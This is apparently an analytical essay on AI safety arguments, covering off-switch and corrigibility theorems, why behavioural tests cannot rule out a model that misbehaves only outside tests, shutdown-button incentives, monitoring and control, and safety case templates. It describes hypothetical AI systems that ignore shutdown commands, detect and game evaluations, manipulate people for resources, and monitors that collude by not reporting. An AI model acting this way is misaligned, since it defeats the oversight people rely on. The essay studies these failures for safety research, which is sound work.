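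Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it would do better by ignoring the command. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply, since it requires the robot's probabilities to be correct. In the earlier example, a robot unsure whether the action was worth +4 or +9 would have the same problem, because a robot can gain from deferring only if it assigns some probability to the action being harmful.

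Carey's objection is serious because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. A theorem that the switch works if the programmers made no relevant mistake offers little assurance in that situation. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on less, for example only on a small, verified module that always carries out a shutdown command. With that module, the human in the example can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This yields 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

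The module also leaves a case uncovered, because a faulty robot may find a way to avoid the situations in which the human can give the command. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large enough reward makes a correctly working robot shut down too. If the reward only matches what the robot would have received by continuing, whether it avoids the button or lets the human stop it depends on whether avoiding the button brings a slight net gain or a slight net loss.

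Carey's example shows that "the robot is uncertain about human preferences" is too weak a condition to base a safety argument on. It doesn't show how often such failures would happen, because Carey invented the 10% error rate and the loss of 50.

### From obedience to benefit

An AI that leaves its switch alone can still do harm if nobody presses the switch. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that three conditions are together sufficient for an AI to be beneficial, meaning that its expected value to the human is at least zero:

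- *Obedience:* the AI shuts down whenever the human asks it to.
- *Vigilance:* the human asks for a shutdown whenever the available information implies that continuing would be worse on average than shutting down.
- *Caution:* shutting the AI down has an expected value of at least zero.

If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human asks for a shutdown and the obedient AI complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The result is therefore at least as good on average as shutting down, which, by Caution, is worth at least zero. Without Caution, an AI could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would have to keep it running.

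Obedience isn't necessary for benefit, because an AI that ignored instructions but always stopped at the right moment would be beneficial too. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the guarantee is weak enough to allow an AI to cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, since the cure outweighs the manipulation.

An AI can also have a positive expected value despite a small chance of disaster. If an outcome worth −900 has a 1 in 1,000 chance and every other outcome is worth +1, the expected value is about 0.1. Carey and Everitt assume that the values already reflect any aversion to risk. A safety case that limits the probability of a catastrophe can't use their theorem without a justification for such a scale of values.

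Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to guarantee that an AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi defines corrigibility by five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Nayebi's AI maximizes a weighted sum of five scores. From the largest weight to the smallest, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task well.

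Suppose the weights are 10 for waiting, 5 for preserving the switch, 4 for truth, 1 for irreversible effects and 0.1 for the task. The scores for waiting and truth are +1 or −1, the penalty for irreversible effects is 0 or 1, and the task score lies between −1 and +1. An AI that acts without approval loses 20 points compared with waiting. It could gain at most 8 + 1 + 0.2 = 9.2 points from truth, irreversible effects and the task, so it always does better by waiting. Nayebi proves that with suitable gaps between the weights, every optimal policy in a single round waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects.

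This works even when the human is irrational or knows less than the AI, because the objective directly rewards the AI for waiting. In the file-deletion example, an assistant that always waited in silence would earn an average of 1 instead of 1.75. If it could truthfully tell the human which system the code was for, the human could refuse both bad combinations, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

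Developers would have to train an AI to have these scores, and training is never exact. Nayebi therefore bounds the probability that the AI acts without approval, lies or has irreversible effects:

P(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × error in the learned objective)

C depends on the gaps between the weights and is about 1.5 in the example. To keep the probability of failure below 1 in 10,000, even with perfect planning, the error in the learned objective would have to stay below about 0.000017, on a scale that runs from roughly −20 to +14. The theorem also requires the error to stay below this limit in every possible history, so a low average error on test data is not enough. Untested situations are a problem here, as they are for an ordinary safety argument, because the error might be larger in those histories.

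To get from corrigibility to benefit, Nayebi relies on Carey and Everitt's theorem and assumes Vigilance and Caution. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. The proof consists of two examples:

- The AI's action is worth −2, a shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. A corrigible AI waits, tells the truth, gets approval and does the harm.
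- The action has a small positive value, and the AI disables its off switch and takes it. The result is beneficial, but the AI is not corrigible.

Corrigibility is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for benefit. The harmful example violates both Caution and Vigilance, but even if a shutdown were worth 0, the human who approves would still end up with −2.

A vigilant overseer has to respond to what the AI's actual policy implies, so somebody who watches closely but misjudges the AI's plan isn't vigilant. QinetiQ came close to being the human who approves everything when it approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

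Nayebi extends the results to AIs that act over many steps and create copies of themselves, but the guarantees become much weaker. Suitable weights are enough only if the AI values each step at less than a third of the one before it, and for more patient AIs Nayebi relies on limiting the rewards. The guarantee of benefit also requires that, in every history without a safety failure, the task's value be at least the maximum value of a single step. Since it can't exceed that maximum, it would have to equal it every time, and even then the formula allows no error.

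That problem looks fixable. The proof allows for the possibility that a shutdown is worth the maximum at every step, so a designer who knew that a shutdown was worth 0 could derive a more useful bound. But a developer could not cite the current multi-step theorem as evidence that a real AI agent will do more good than harm.

### Proofs about a model of the world

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general approach called "guaranteed safe AI". In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

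These parts resemble Jackson and Zave's rule for software, with the world model in place of the domain assumptions and the specification in place of the requirement. The proof has the same limits, so it could not protect the payment assistant's company from a false account number that counts as correct in the world model, or from a harm that the specification leaves out.

The developer must therefore also argue that the world model covers everything relevant and that the specification rules out every unacceptable harm. No verifier can establish either claim, and critics can reasonably doubt that anyone could write an adequate model of a world that contains people, markets and other AI systems.

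Defenders can reply that an inexact model is enough if it allows for a range of possibilities, such as any account number being false, because the proof then holds wherever in that range the truth lies. But a wider range makes the proof harder to find, and if the model allows for everything, no useful AI will pass. The approach looks most promising where the proof needs only a few well-established facts. For example, a proof about the payment assistant's separate bank account needs only a model of the bank's rules.

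Another objection is that no general method of verification can exist. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every AI and environment, whether the AI will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could also decide whether any computer program will eventually stop, which is known to be impossible. This rules out a universal checker, but not a proof about one AI. Programmers often prove that their own programs will stop, because they write them in a way that makes the proof possible. The objection is therefore much stronger against verifying a large neural network after training than against designing a system to be verifiable from the start.

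Nayebi also argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The proposed check runs the AI repeatedly in simulation, adds random noise to protect privacy, and passes the AI if the estimated frequency of violations is below 1/4. This can work for an AI that either always or never violates the rules within those steps. But the definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be zero, and an AI that broke the rules in a tenth of its runs would usually pass.

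Writing the specification may also require a lot of communication. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) analyses how many messages a human and an AI must exchange before they roughly agree on how good an outcome is. Even if both are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, the number of messages in Nayebi's method grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. A task with only 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion states. This is a reason to prefer specifications that list a few things the AI must never do over those that try to capture everything people want, though a short list is more likely to omit something.

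### What tests can't identify

Developers of today's language models can't read a model's objective from its design, so they mostly infer it from behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests of behaviour can't single out an aligned model under three assumptions:

1. The testers observe the model in a finite set of situations.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour can depend on signs that a test is under way.
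3. At least two of the possible models behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere.

Suppose version A of the coding assistant never writes malicious code, while version B inserts some into real work but never into a task that looks like a test. If every test task looks like a test, any set of results is equally probable for A and B, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

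The proof takes only a few lines because the third assumption almost states the conclusion. The result's practical importance depends on whether models like version B exist and how likely a developer is to have one. To show that they can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open language model to give one of two harmless labels, depending on whether its instructions described an evaluation or ordinary use. With the original wording, the model chose the intended label every time on new prompts.

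The demonstration shows that someone can deliberately produce such a model with ordinary training methods, but not that those methods produce one by accident. The trained behaviour was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label only 16% of the time and usually gave no valid label. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that test results are a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. But it also suggests that testers could expose a crude version B by varying their wording and seeing it behave oddly.

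### What clean tests are still worth

Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that tests are useless. The theorem concerns identifying one model with certainty, whereas a safety case usually needs a probability. A likelihood ratio measures how far a result should shift the odds between two hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the model is safe) / P(result if the model is unsafe)

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

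Suppose a developer gives starting probabilities to three of the possibilities considered earlier for the coding assistant, and then sees 2,000 clean tests:

| The assistant writes malicious code in | Probability before testing | Chance of 2,000 clean tests | Probability after 2,000 clean tests | Probability after unlimited clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tasks | 70% | 100% | 85% | 87.5% |
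| 1 task in 1,000, including tests | 20% | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| real tasks only | 10% | 100% | 12% | 12.5% |

The likelihood ratio between a safe assistant and one that fails in 1 task in 1,000 is 1/0.135, or about 7.4, but the ratio between a safe assistant and one that misbehaves only in real tasks is 1. The odds between the safe assistant and the one that misbehaves only in real tasks therefore stay at 7 to 1 however many tests the developer runs, so the probability that the assistant is safe can't rise above 87.5%. Clean tests also make it slightly more likely that the assistant misbehaves only in real tasks, because they make it less likely that it fails in 1 task in 1,000.

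The starting probabilities are guesses, and a reviewer who gave the test-dependent assistant 1% instead of 10% would reach a much more reassuring conclusion. The theorem can't show which guess is right. For that, the reviewer needs evidence about how often training produces test-dependent assistants, or tests on which the two assistants would behave differently.

A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how much the right kind of test can help. A simulated agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In the test layouts there are always visible guardrails, but under deployment conditions they are present only half the time. One policy always avoids the lava, while the other takes risky shortcuts when there are few guardrails. Santos-Grueiro ran each policy 100,000 times in each setting:

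| Policy | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.381% |

If we treat these percentages as the true failure rates, 9 failures in 100,000 test runs give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06 in favour of the safe policy. One safe run under deployment conditions gives a likelihood ratio of 99.976/51.619, or about 1.9. Ten such runs give about 740, so they are far more informative than the 100,000 test runs. A single failure under those conditions favours the risky policy by about 2,000 to 1.

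The testers could get this evidence without a real deployment by removing the guardrails from half of their test layouts, if they realised that the guardrails mattered. With a language model, the feature that distinguishes a test from real use might be the formatting of a prompt or the tidiness of a task, and the testers may not know which.

Making tests look more like real work helps even if they don't know. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in use:

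difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information)

The difference is the largest gap between any behaviour's probability in tests and its probability in real use. The information measures how much the model's observations reveal about which setting it is in, and it is zero if the model can't tell them apart. If the information is 0.005, the probability of malicious code can be at most 10 percentage points higher in real use than in tests. Lowering that limit to 0.01 percentage points would require the information to be no more than 0.000000005, which would be extremely hard to demonstrate for a real model.

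Disguised tests can be useful even if the assistant sometimes recognises them. Suppose the test-dependent assistant would put malicious code into 1 real task in 100, and mistakes half of the disguised tests for real work. It would then fail 1 disguised test in 200. The probability that it passes 2,000 of them is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would almost rule it out. This assumes that it judges each test separately. If all 2,000 tests share one giveaway, and there is a 50% chance that the assistant recognises it every time, the probability of a clean record is at least 50%. The likelihood ratio is then at most 2, however many tests with the same giveaway are added.

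## How alignment plans use lists of required properties

Most plans for making advanced AI safe list properties that a system should have, or research that somebody should finish, without stating any theorems. Readers have to work out from the wording whether the list is meant to be necessary, sufficient or just a good place to start.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an imaginary agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts to maximise a utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. Soares and colleagues wrote that a good function for such an agent "must meet at least" five requirements:

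1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make somebody else press it.
4. It has a reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The words "at least" mean that the listed requirements are necessary, but leave open whether they are sufficient. Soares and colleagues think that failing to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to abandon a project, but they don't claim that an agent meeting all five requirements would be safe. They knew of no utility function that met all five.

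One difficulty is how much to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent's expected reward is 7. If blocking the button reduces its reward by only 1, it could get 9 by doing so, which violates requirement 2. If shutting down is worth 15, its expected reward is 12.5, but it could get 15 by alarming people into pressing the button, which violates requirement 3.

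A proposal called utility indifference adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same amount whether or not somebody presses the button. This removes both incentives in the example, but Soares and colleagues found other faults. For example, an agent writing software for construction machines would not accept even a tiny inconvenience to make those machines obey the shutdown command, so it fails requirement 4.

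Utility indifference can also fail requirement 3. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from the toss. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10. Utility indifference gives the agent the same amount after a press as it expects without one, so with the arm it expects 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and it builds the arm.

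Requirements 4 and 5 also conflict, because making every machine obey takes time away from the normal goal. Soares and colleagues argue against putting obedience first at all costs, since the agent might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

Even an agent that met all five requirements might not be safe. Soares and colleagues point out that "shut down" has no obvious meaning for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the site would keep parts of the agent running for days. They also say a corrigible agent must not deceive its programmers, but an agent could meet the five requirements and still lie about something unrelated to the button, such as how much computing power its work needs.

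Nayebi (2026) restates the five requirements as "Definition 1 (Corrigibility)" in preparation for proving theorems about them. A definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, so this one drops the words "at least" from the 2015 list. That is harmless within a proof, because mathematicians can define terms as they like. But anyone who applies the theorems to a real agent must return to the questions the 2015 list left open, including what "shut down" should mean.

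### Inner and outer alignment

Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, offers a list that is meant to be sufficient. Hubinger's diagram divides alignment into smaller problems and connects them with arrows that represent implications. Solving the smaller problems should solve the larger one, "though not necessarily vice versa". The main terms are easier to follow with the payment assistant, which the company wants to pay suppliers what it owes them:

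- *Outer alignment:* the score that guides training measures what people want. It rewards the assistant for paying genuine debts, not for emptying the inbox.
- *Inner alignment:* if the trained system searches for ways to achieve a goal, that goal matches the score.
- *Objective robustness:* the goal that the system appears to pursue matches the score, whether or not the system works by searching.
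- *Intent alignment:* people would be happy with the results if the system pursued its apparent goal perfectly.
- *Capability robustness:* the system pursues its apparent goal well, even in unfamiliar situations.
- *Impact alignment:* the system does nothing that people would judge to be bad or dangerous.

The diagram has three implications:

Inner alignment → objective robustness

Outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment

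Intent alignment and capability robustness → impact alignment

Hubinger warns that inner and outer alignment together are not enough for impact alignment, because they don't ensure capability robustness. For example, an assistant with exactly the right goals could still confuse yen with yuan the first time it handles a foreign invoice. Inner alignment isn't necessary either, since a system that doesn't work by searching can have objective robustness without inner alignment.

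Commenters tested the definitions with examples. One imagined a robot that wants to win at chess. A weak robot makes good moves, but a stronger one might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger first tried using the definition of outer alignment to decide whether such a goal is aligned. Another commenter noticed that this made the definitions circular, so Hubinger changed the definition of intent alignment to refer to the best possible way of pursuing the goal. Under that definition, even the weak robot has a bad goal if drugging the tea is the best way to win.

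Another commenter gave the example of a well-intentioned AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The commenter couldn't see in what sense the researcher lacks capability robustness. If the researcher doesn't lack it, the argument doesn't cover this case. Hubinger could reply that nobody who causes a catastrophe by mistake is pursuing a good goal well. That would save the implication, but then a developer could establish capability robustness only by ruling out every catastrophic mistake, which is much of what the argument was supposed to show.

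*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) criticises a plan based on the split between inner and outer alignment. The plan is to write a score that captures almost exactly what people want, train the AI on it, and make the AI care only about that score. Suppose the score is the number of diamonds that a very smart person expects a plan to produce. An AI that cares only about this score has a reason to look for plans that fool the person. Turner suspects that making the score impossible to fool is harder than the whole alignment problem.

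Turner also thinks it is unnecessary, because training shapes an AI as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. In Turner's view, people didn't get their values by adopting a scoring rule and caring only about the score.

If Turner is right, inner and outer alignment could help to guarantee safety without either being necessary. According to Turner, nobody knows how to write a score that a powerful AI could safely maximise, even for a task as small as copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Someone who thinks such a score is necessary will conclude that alignment is extremely hard. Turner instead concludes that inner and outer alignment are probably a bad way to divide up the problem, and that failures to write such a score are weak evidence about other approaches.

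Turner's argument is stronger as a criticism of the split than as a case for an alternative. If the score only loosely shapes an AI's goals, developers have less control over the result and still have to show that it is safe. The human example is also only limited reassurance, because few people could be trusted with unlimited power.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from causing harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. The paper covers AGI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

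The plan has two lines of defence against a misaligned AI. The first is to train the AI well, using AI systems to help people judge its work. For example, two copies of a model could each show a human judge the flaws in the other's answers. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, by monitoring the AI and restricting what it can access. To prevent misuse, developers would test for dangerous capabilities, protect the model from theft and keep attackers from using those capabilities.

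Shah and colleagues chose these research areas partly because they "appear necessary for risk reduction". They say that good oversight and training could be sufficient in principle, but they expect gaps in practice, so they add the second line of defence. They call the whole approach "a roadmap rather than a solution" and rightly don't conclude that an AI built this way would be safe, because measures that appear necessary may not be sufficient.

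The plan also rests on assumptions about how AI will develop:

- Developers will keep using broadly the current methods.
- AI abilities will not stop at the human level.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI that does research could speed up its own development.
- Abilities will not make large jumps unless computing power and research effort do.

Their plan relies heavily on the last assumption, approximate continuity, which lets them test their methods on each generation of AI and leave much more powerful systems for later. They think that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human workers, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

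Continuity doesn't guarantee enough time to react, however. Progress is continuous if abilities rise slightly with each doubling of computing power and research effort, whether a doubling takes a year or a week. But if it takes a week, a developer who needs four weeks for tests will always be four doublings behind. Shah and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving AI more of the safety work, which would make the plan also depend on whether that AI is trustworthy.

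They leave several dangers out of the plan, including AI whose goals drift over time, new risks from superintelligence, honest mistakes by AI, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and systems when no single one is at fault. They say governance is at least as important as their technical work, because an attacker who can't misuse one company's AI can switch to a less careful competitor's.

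Shah and colleagues also propose a good way to look for uncovered cases, which they call an alignment stress test. A team takes a safety argument, finds a property that the argument relies on, and tries to make that property fail. For example, the claim "if we train models with human feedback, they will be honest" doesn't mention where people will use the models, so the team may look for a failure in any situation. Shah and colleagues warn that stress tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out.

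### Conditions for dangerous power-seeking

An author can also list what an AI would need in order to be dangerous. Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, gives three sets of prerequisites for an AI to seek power against its developers' wishes:

- *Agency:* the AI makes plans, acts on them consistently, and considers plans that involve seizing power.
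- *Motivation:* it cares about the effects of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and use it.
- *Incentives:* given all its options and motives, seizing power looks better to it than behaving well.

If all three are necessary, removing any one prevents this kind of power-seeking. Like an inability argument, this reasoning can leave some cases uncovered. Carlsmith claims only that the three are the prerequisites for "paradigmatic" power-seeking, in which the AI wants power as a means to some other end. The argument would not cover an AI that copied power-seeking behaviour from its training data without planning, or one that did harm without seeking power, such as a payment assistant that paid a fraudster.

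Carlsmith expects most capable AI agents to meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, because companies want assistants that can carry out long projects. He explains the remaining prerequisites, which concern incentives, with the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying, stealing and breaking other moral rules, how much she fears getting caught, and how likely she is to succeed.

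Carlsmith gives no formula, but a simple one shows how these interact:

value of stealing = P(success) × (value of the money − dislike of the wrongdoing) − P(failure) × cost of failure

Suppose the money is worth 100 to her, failure would cost her 60, and keeping her job is worth 10.

| Chance of success | Dislike of the wrongdoing | Value of stealing | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 0 | Keeps her job |
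| 90% | 40 | 48 | Steals |
| 90% | 90 | 3 | Keeps her job |

A company can prevent an employee from stealing either by making theft harder or by hiring someone with stronger scruples. For AI, Carlsmith calls these approaches option control and motivation control. Carlsmith thinks researchers pay too much attention to the extremes, which are an AI that people could trust with any amount of power and controls that would work however bad the AI's motives were. Societies combine the two approaches to prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith also rejects trust with arbitrary power as the standard for success.

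On this account, whether motives are safe depends on the options available. The employee has the same motives in the first two rows of the table, but she steals once the odds improve. The claim that an AI has safe motivations can therefore support a safety argument only when combined with a claim about what the AI will be able to do.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a mixture may not work for an AI so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure, and could probably find a way to take over that didn't violate its scruples. Seizing power would then only have to look slightly better to it than not doing so. Carlsmith thinks that people should try not to create such an AI, and that they may well succeed.

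### Is interpretability necessary?

Researchers also disagree about individual ingredients of alignment plans. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal workings to find the concepts and algorithms it uses. Barak (2025) writes in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that mechanistic interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment".

Barak reports the standard argument that interpretability is necessary, which is that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system they don't understand. Barak answers that people already control corporations and complex software without fully understanding them, by making them meet specifications, regulations and contracts. Barak also suspects that AI systems are messy inside. If so, a description simple enough for people to understand would be wrong too often, and safety needs reliability more than it needs understanding.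 Barak still considers interpretability useful for diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods produces more deception, and accepts that it may turn out to be necessary.

The best reason to think so is that a misaligned AI might deliberately behave well in tests. Shah and colleagues write that it is hard to tell conclusively from behaviour whether an AI is aligned, but that the internal algorithms behind honest and deceptive behaviour should differ. Examining those algorithms might therefore expose a model like version B of the coding assistant, which misbehaves only outside tests.

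Ordinary software can have this problem too. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the tests. This weakens Barak's comparison, since meeting a specification in a test was not enough. But researchers discovered the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road, without understanding the code, which supports Barak's conclusion.

Much of the dispute is about what interpretability might be necessary for. An AI can be aligned even if nobody understands how it works. But if a very capable AI can recognise every realistic test, developers may need interpretability to *know* that it is aligned. They may still be able to use the AI safely without interpretability if monitors would catch any harmful action in time. Shah and colleagues allow for safety arguments of that kind, and they don't claim that all of them require interpretability.

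They agree with Barak that current interpretability isn't sufficient, and in 2025 they judged it very far from giving the confidence a safety argument would need. The most ambitious idea, enumerative safety, is to list every concept a model uses and check that none is dangerous. This would require confidence that the list is complete. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding concepts, reconstructs the model's internal activity only approximately, and the part it misses may contain other concepts.

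### Could an aligned AI still become unsafe?

Even proven alignment might not be sufficient for safety, partly because people could misuse an aligned system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an aligned AGI would still create a substantial risk of people using it to cause a catastrophe. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, though in principle alignment doesn't have to. If they are right, work on alignment can make another condition for safety, the absence of catastrophic misuse, less likely to hold.

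An AI that does whatever its user wants will help a user who wants to do harm. Whether a list of required properties covers this case depends on what "aligned" means. Under Hubinger's definition of impact alignment, an AI that gives such help is not aligned. A plan that relies on this broader definition must show that the AI understands and shares its developers' aims and that it also refuses harmful requests.

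Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) presents a more radical argument without endorsing it. Petillo says standard alignment theory requires four things to go well. Developers must be able to give a superintelligent AI reliable goals, choose goals that they themselves would accept, choose goals that humanity would accept too, and make sure reckless people don't replace safe systems with unsafe ones. The argument adds a fifth requirement, that a safe system stay safe at scale and over the long term.

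According to the argument, this fifth requirement is impossible to meet. A superintelligence that repairs and extends itself can't predict every effect of the changes. Some of its parts will happen to promote their own growth, and natural selection will favour those parts over the ones that serve the original goals. The AI can't exert enough control to stop this. Machines also need different conditions from living things and have a competitive advantage over them, so the growth of machines eventually destroys all biological life.

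Several commenters thought the claim about control was the main weakness. One replied that engineers run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that an intelligent system can use backups and spare resources to cancel out small errors before they accumulate. Defenders answered that a system that keeps learning and rebuilding itself is different from those engineers run, and that failures often come from something the controllers didn't think to model. They cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though the company and its regulator had procedures meant to prevent such failures.

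A commenter also suggested that an aligned AI would foresee the danger and shut itself down. A defender objected that the AI might have other goals by then.

The claim that staying safe is a separate requirement is much easier to accept than the claim that it is impossible. Petillo leaves the proof of the claim about control to others and aims only to show that the argument is plausible. Even if some error is unavoidable, errors may not accumulate. If an AI has a 1% chance of going permanently wrong every year, it has only a 37% chance of staying safe for a century. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves each year, the total chance of failure never reaches 2%. A proof that staying safe is impossible would have to rule out such a decline.

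A developer can avoid much of the dispute by claiming safety only for a fixed deployment window, as long as people can still withdraw the system afterwards.

### How a list turns into a guarantee

Most of these authors avoid the converse error, and several warn readers about it. But some passages make it easy to go from "these things are required" to "these things are enough". These texts can't show how common the error is, because they are well known and their authors state their limits unusually carefully. Finding out would require a random sample of plans, with several reviewers classifying each one. Close reading also can't show how many readers a passage misleads, or what a company does in practice.

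Turning a list of requirements into a table of contents can make necessary conditions look sufficient. Shah and colleagues chose research areas partly because they appeared necessary, and their paper has a section on each. A manager could use those sections as a checklist and tick them off as teams finished the work, but, as in the payment assistant's GSN diagram, no item on that checklist would represent the claim that the areas are jointly sufficient. Shah and colleagues guard against this by calling the paper a roadmap and by including sections on stress tests and safety cases, where somebody would have to defend that claim.

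Limits on scope can also disappear when somebody summarises a plan. Google DeepMind announced the paper in a blog post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* by Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025):

| The paper | The announcement |
|---|---|
| The four risk areas are not exhaustive | The approach is "systematic and comprehensive" |
| Mistakes and structural risks are out of scope | The paper explores all four areas, "with a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment" |
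| Goal drift and new risks from superintelligence are left for future work | Not mentioned |
| It is unclear how to show that training covers enough of the situations an AI may face | Training and other work can cover "a range of situations", "creating AI that can be trusted" |

The announcement does keep the word "roadmap" and says that many challenges remain open. Summaries can also drop the qualifications from critics' claims. Turner wrote about "one alignment strategy" and added that the criticism doesn't apply equally to every version of the inner and outer split. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a two-sentence summary by an AI research centre, refers to "one prevalent alignment strategy" but omits Turner's qualification.

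A third way is to measure a substitute for the property that matters. To check their safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues propose having a team try to cause "proxy harm", a harmless substitute for actual harm. They describe the inference "if we can't cause proxy harm, attackers can't cause actual harm" as naive, because attackers may try much harder. They suggest giving the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. This makes the test harder to pass, but someone still has to argue that the proxy harm resembles the actual harm. In Turner's diamond example, the AI itself makes this kind of substitution by pursuing the measurement instead of the diamonds.

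People can also combine partial safeguards as if their failures were independent. Barak recommends many layers of defence and argues that detecting misuse is more important than refusing harmful requests, because an attacker needs to get past refusals only once but must escape detection on every request. Suppose a monitor catches 5% of harmful requests. If detection is independent for each request, an attacker who makes 100 requests has a 99.4% chance of being caught. But if the attacker has a 20% chance of knowing a wording that the monitor never detects, the chance of being caught can't exceed 80%, however many requests the attacker makes.

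Barak says monitors must withstand deliberate attacks, and meeting that requirement would reduce this problem. Shah and colleagues raise a similar concern about using AI to monitor AI, since a misaligned monitor might deliberately not report what it detects. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, the fault that makes the model dangerous may also stop the monitor from reporting problems.

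## How AI safety case templates argue for sufficiency

A safety case must include an argument that the safety measures are sufficient, whereas an alignment plan can leave that question open. Since 2024, researchers have published templates and sketches of such arguments, which a developer could fill in with evidence about a real system.

### Where the early templates look for completeness

Clymer and colleagues proposed a six-step framework based on traditional methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a machine could fail and what would happen if it did.

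1. Describe the whole system, including its software and the people who run it, and the setting in which it will operate.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the weights without help from the AI.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, such as one AI agent and the program that monitors it.
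5. Argue that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Argue that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one by interacting.

For the last two steps, the developer can use an inability argument or one of three other types. A control argument relies on safeguards that would stop the AI from causing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the AI could cause a catastrophe but won't. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned people's trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these types in that order as AI becomes more capable. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful AI, and none got the top rating on all three.

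Steps 5 and 6 cover every case in which subsystems cause harm, because a subsystem that causes harm does so either with or without meaningful help from the others.

Step 2 is different because it produces a list. The later steps argue only against outcomes on that list, so they don't address any outcome the developer leaves off. Clymer and colleagues show how to break a broad outcome into narrower ones, but they don't explain how to show that the list is complete.

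In Step 6, Clymer and colleagues also list three things that many AI systems could do together: attack at the same moment to overwhelm their controls, threaten to stop running hospitals or power grids, or combine their intelligence to develop a weapon. They say this list is not comprehensive. They also name possible reasons for many systems to misbehave at once, including dangerous ideas that spread from one AI to another. The cheating that spread through Vaid's teams of agents resembles this, so the list of reasons has been somewhat useful, but one good prediction doesn't show that it is complete.

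Their main remedy is a "risk case", a second document in which independent experts would argue that the system is dangerous. Evaluators would read it alongside the safety case, as a court hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a weak objection to having a second team look for omissions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One of the people involved partly credited the reviewers' lack of bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

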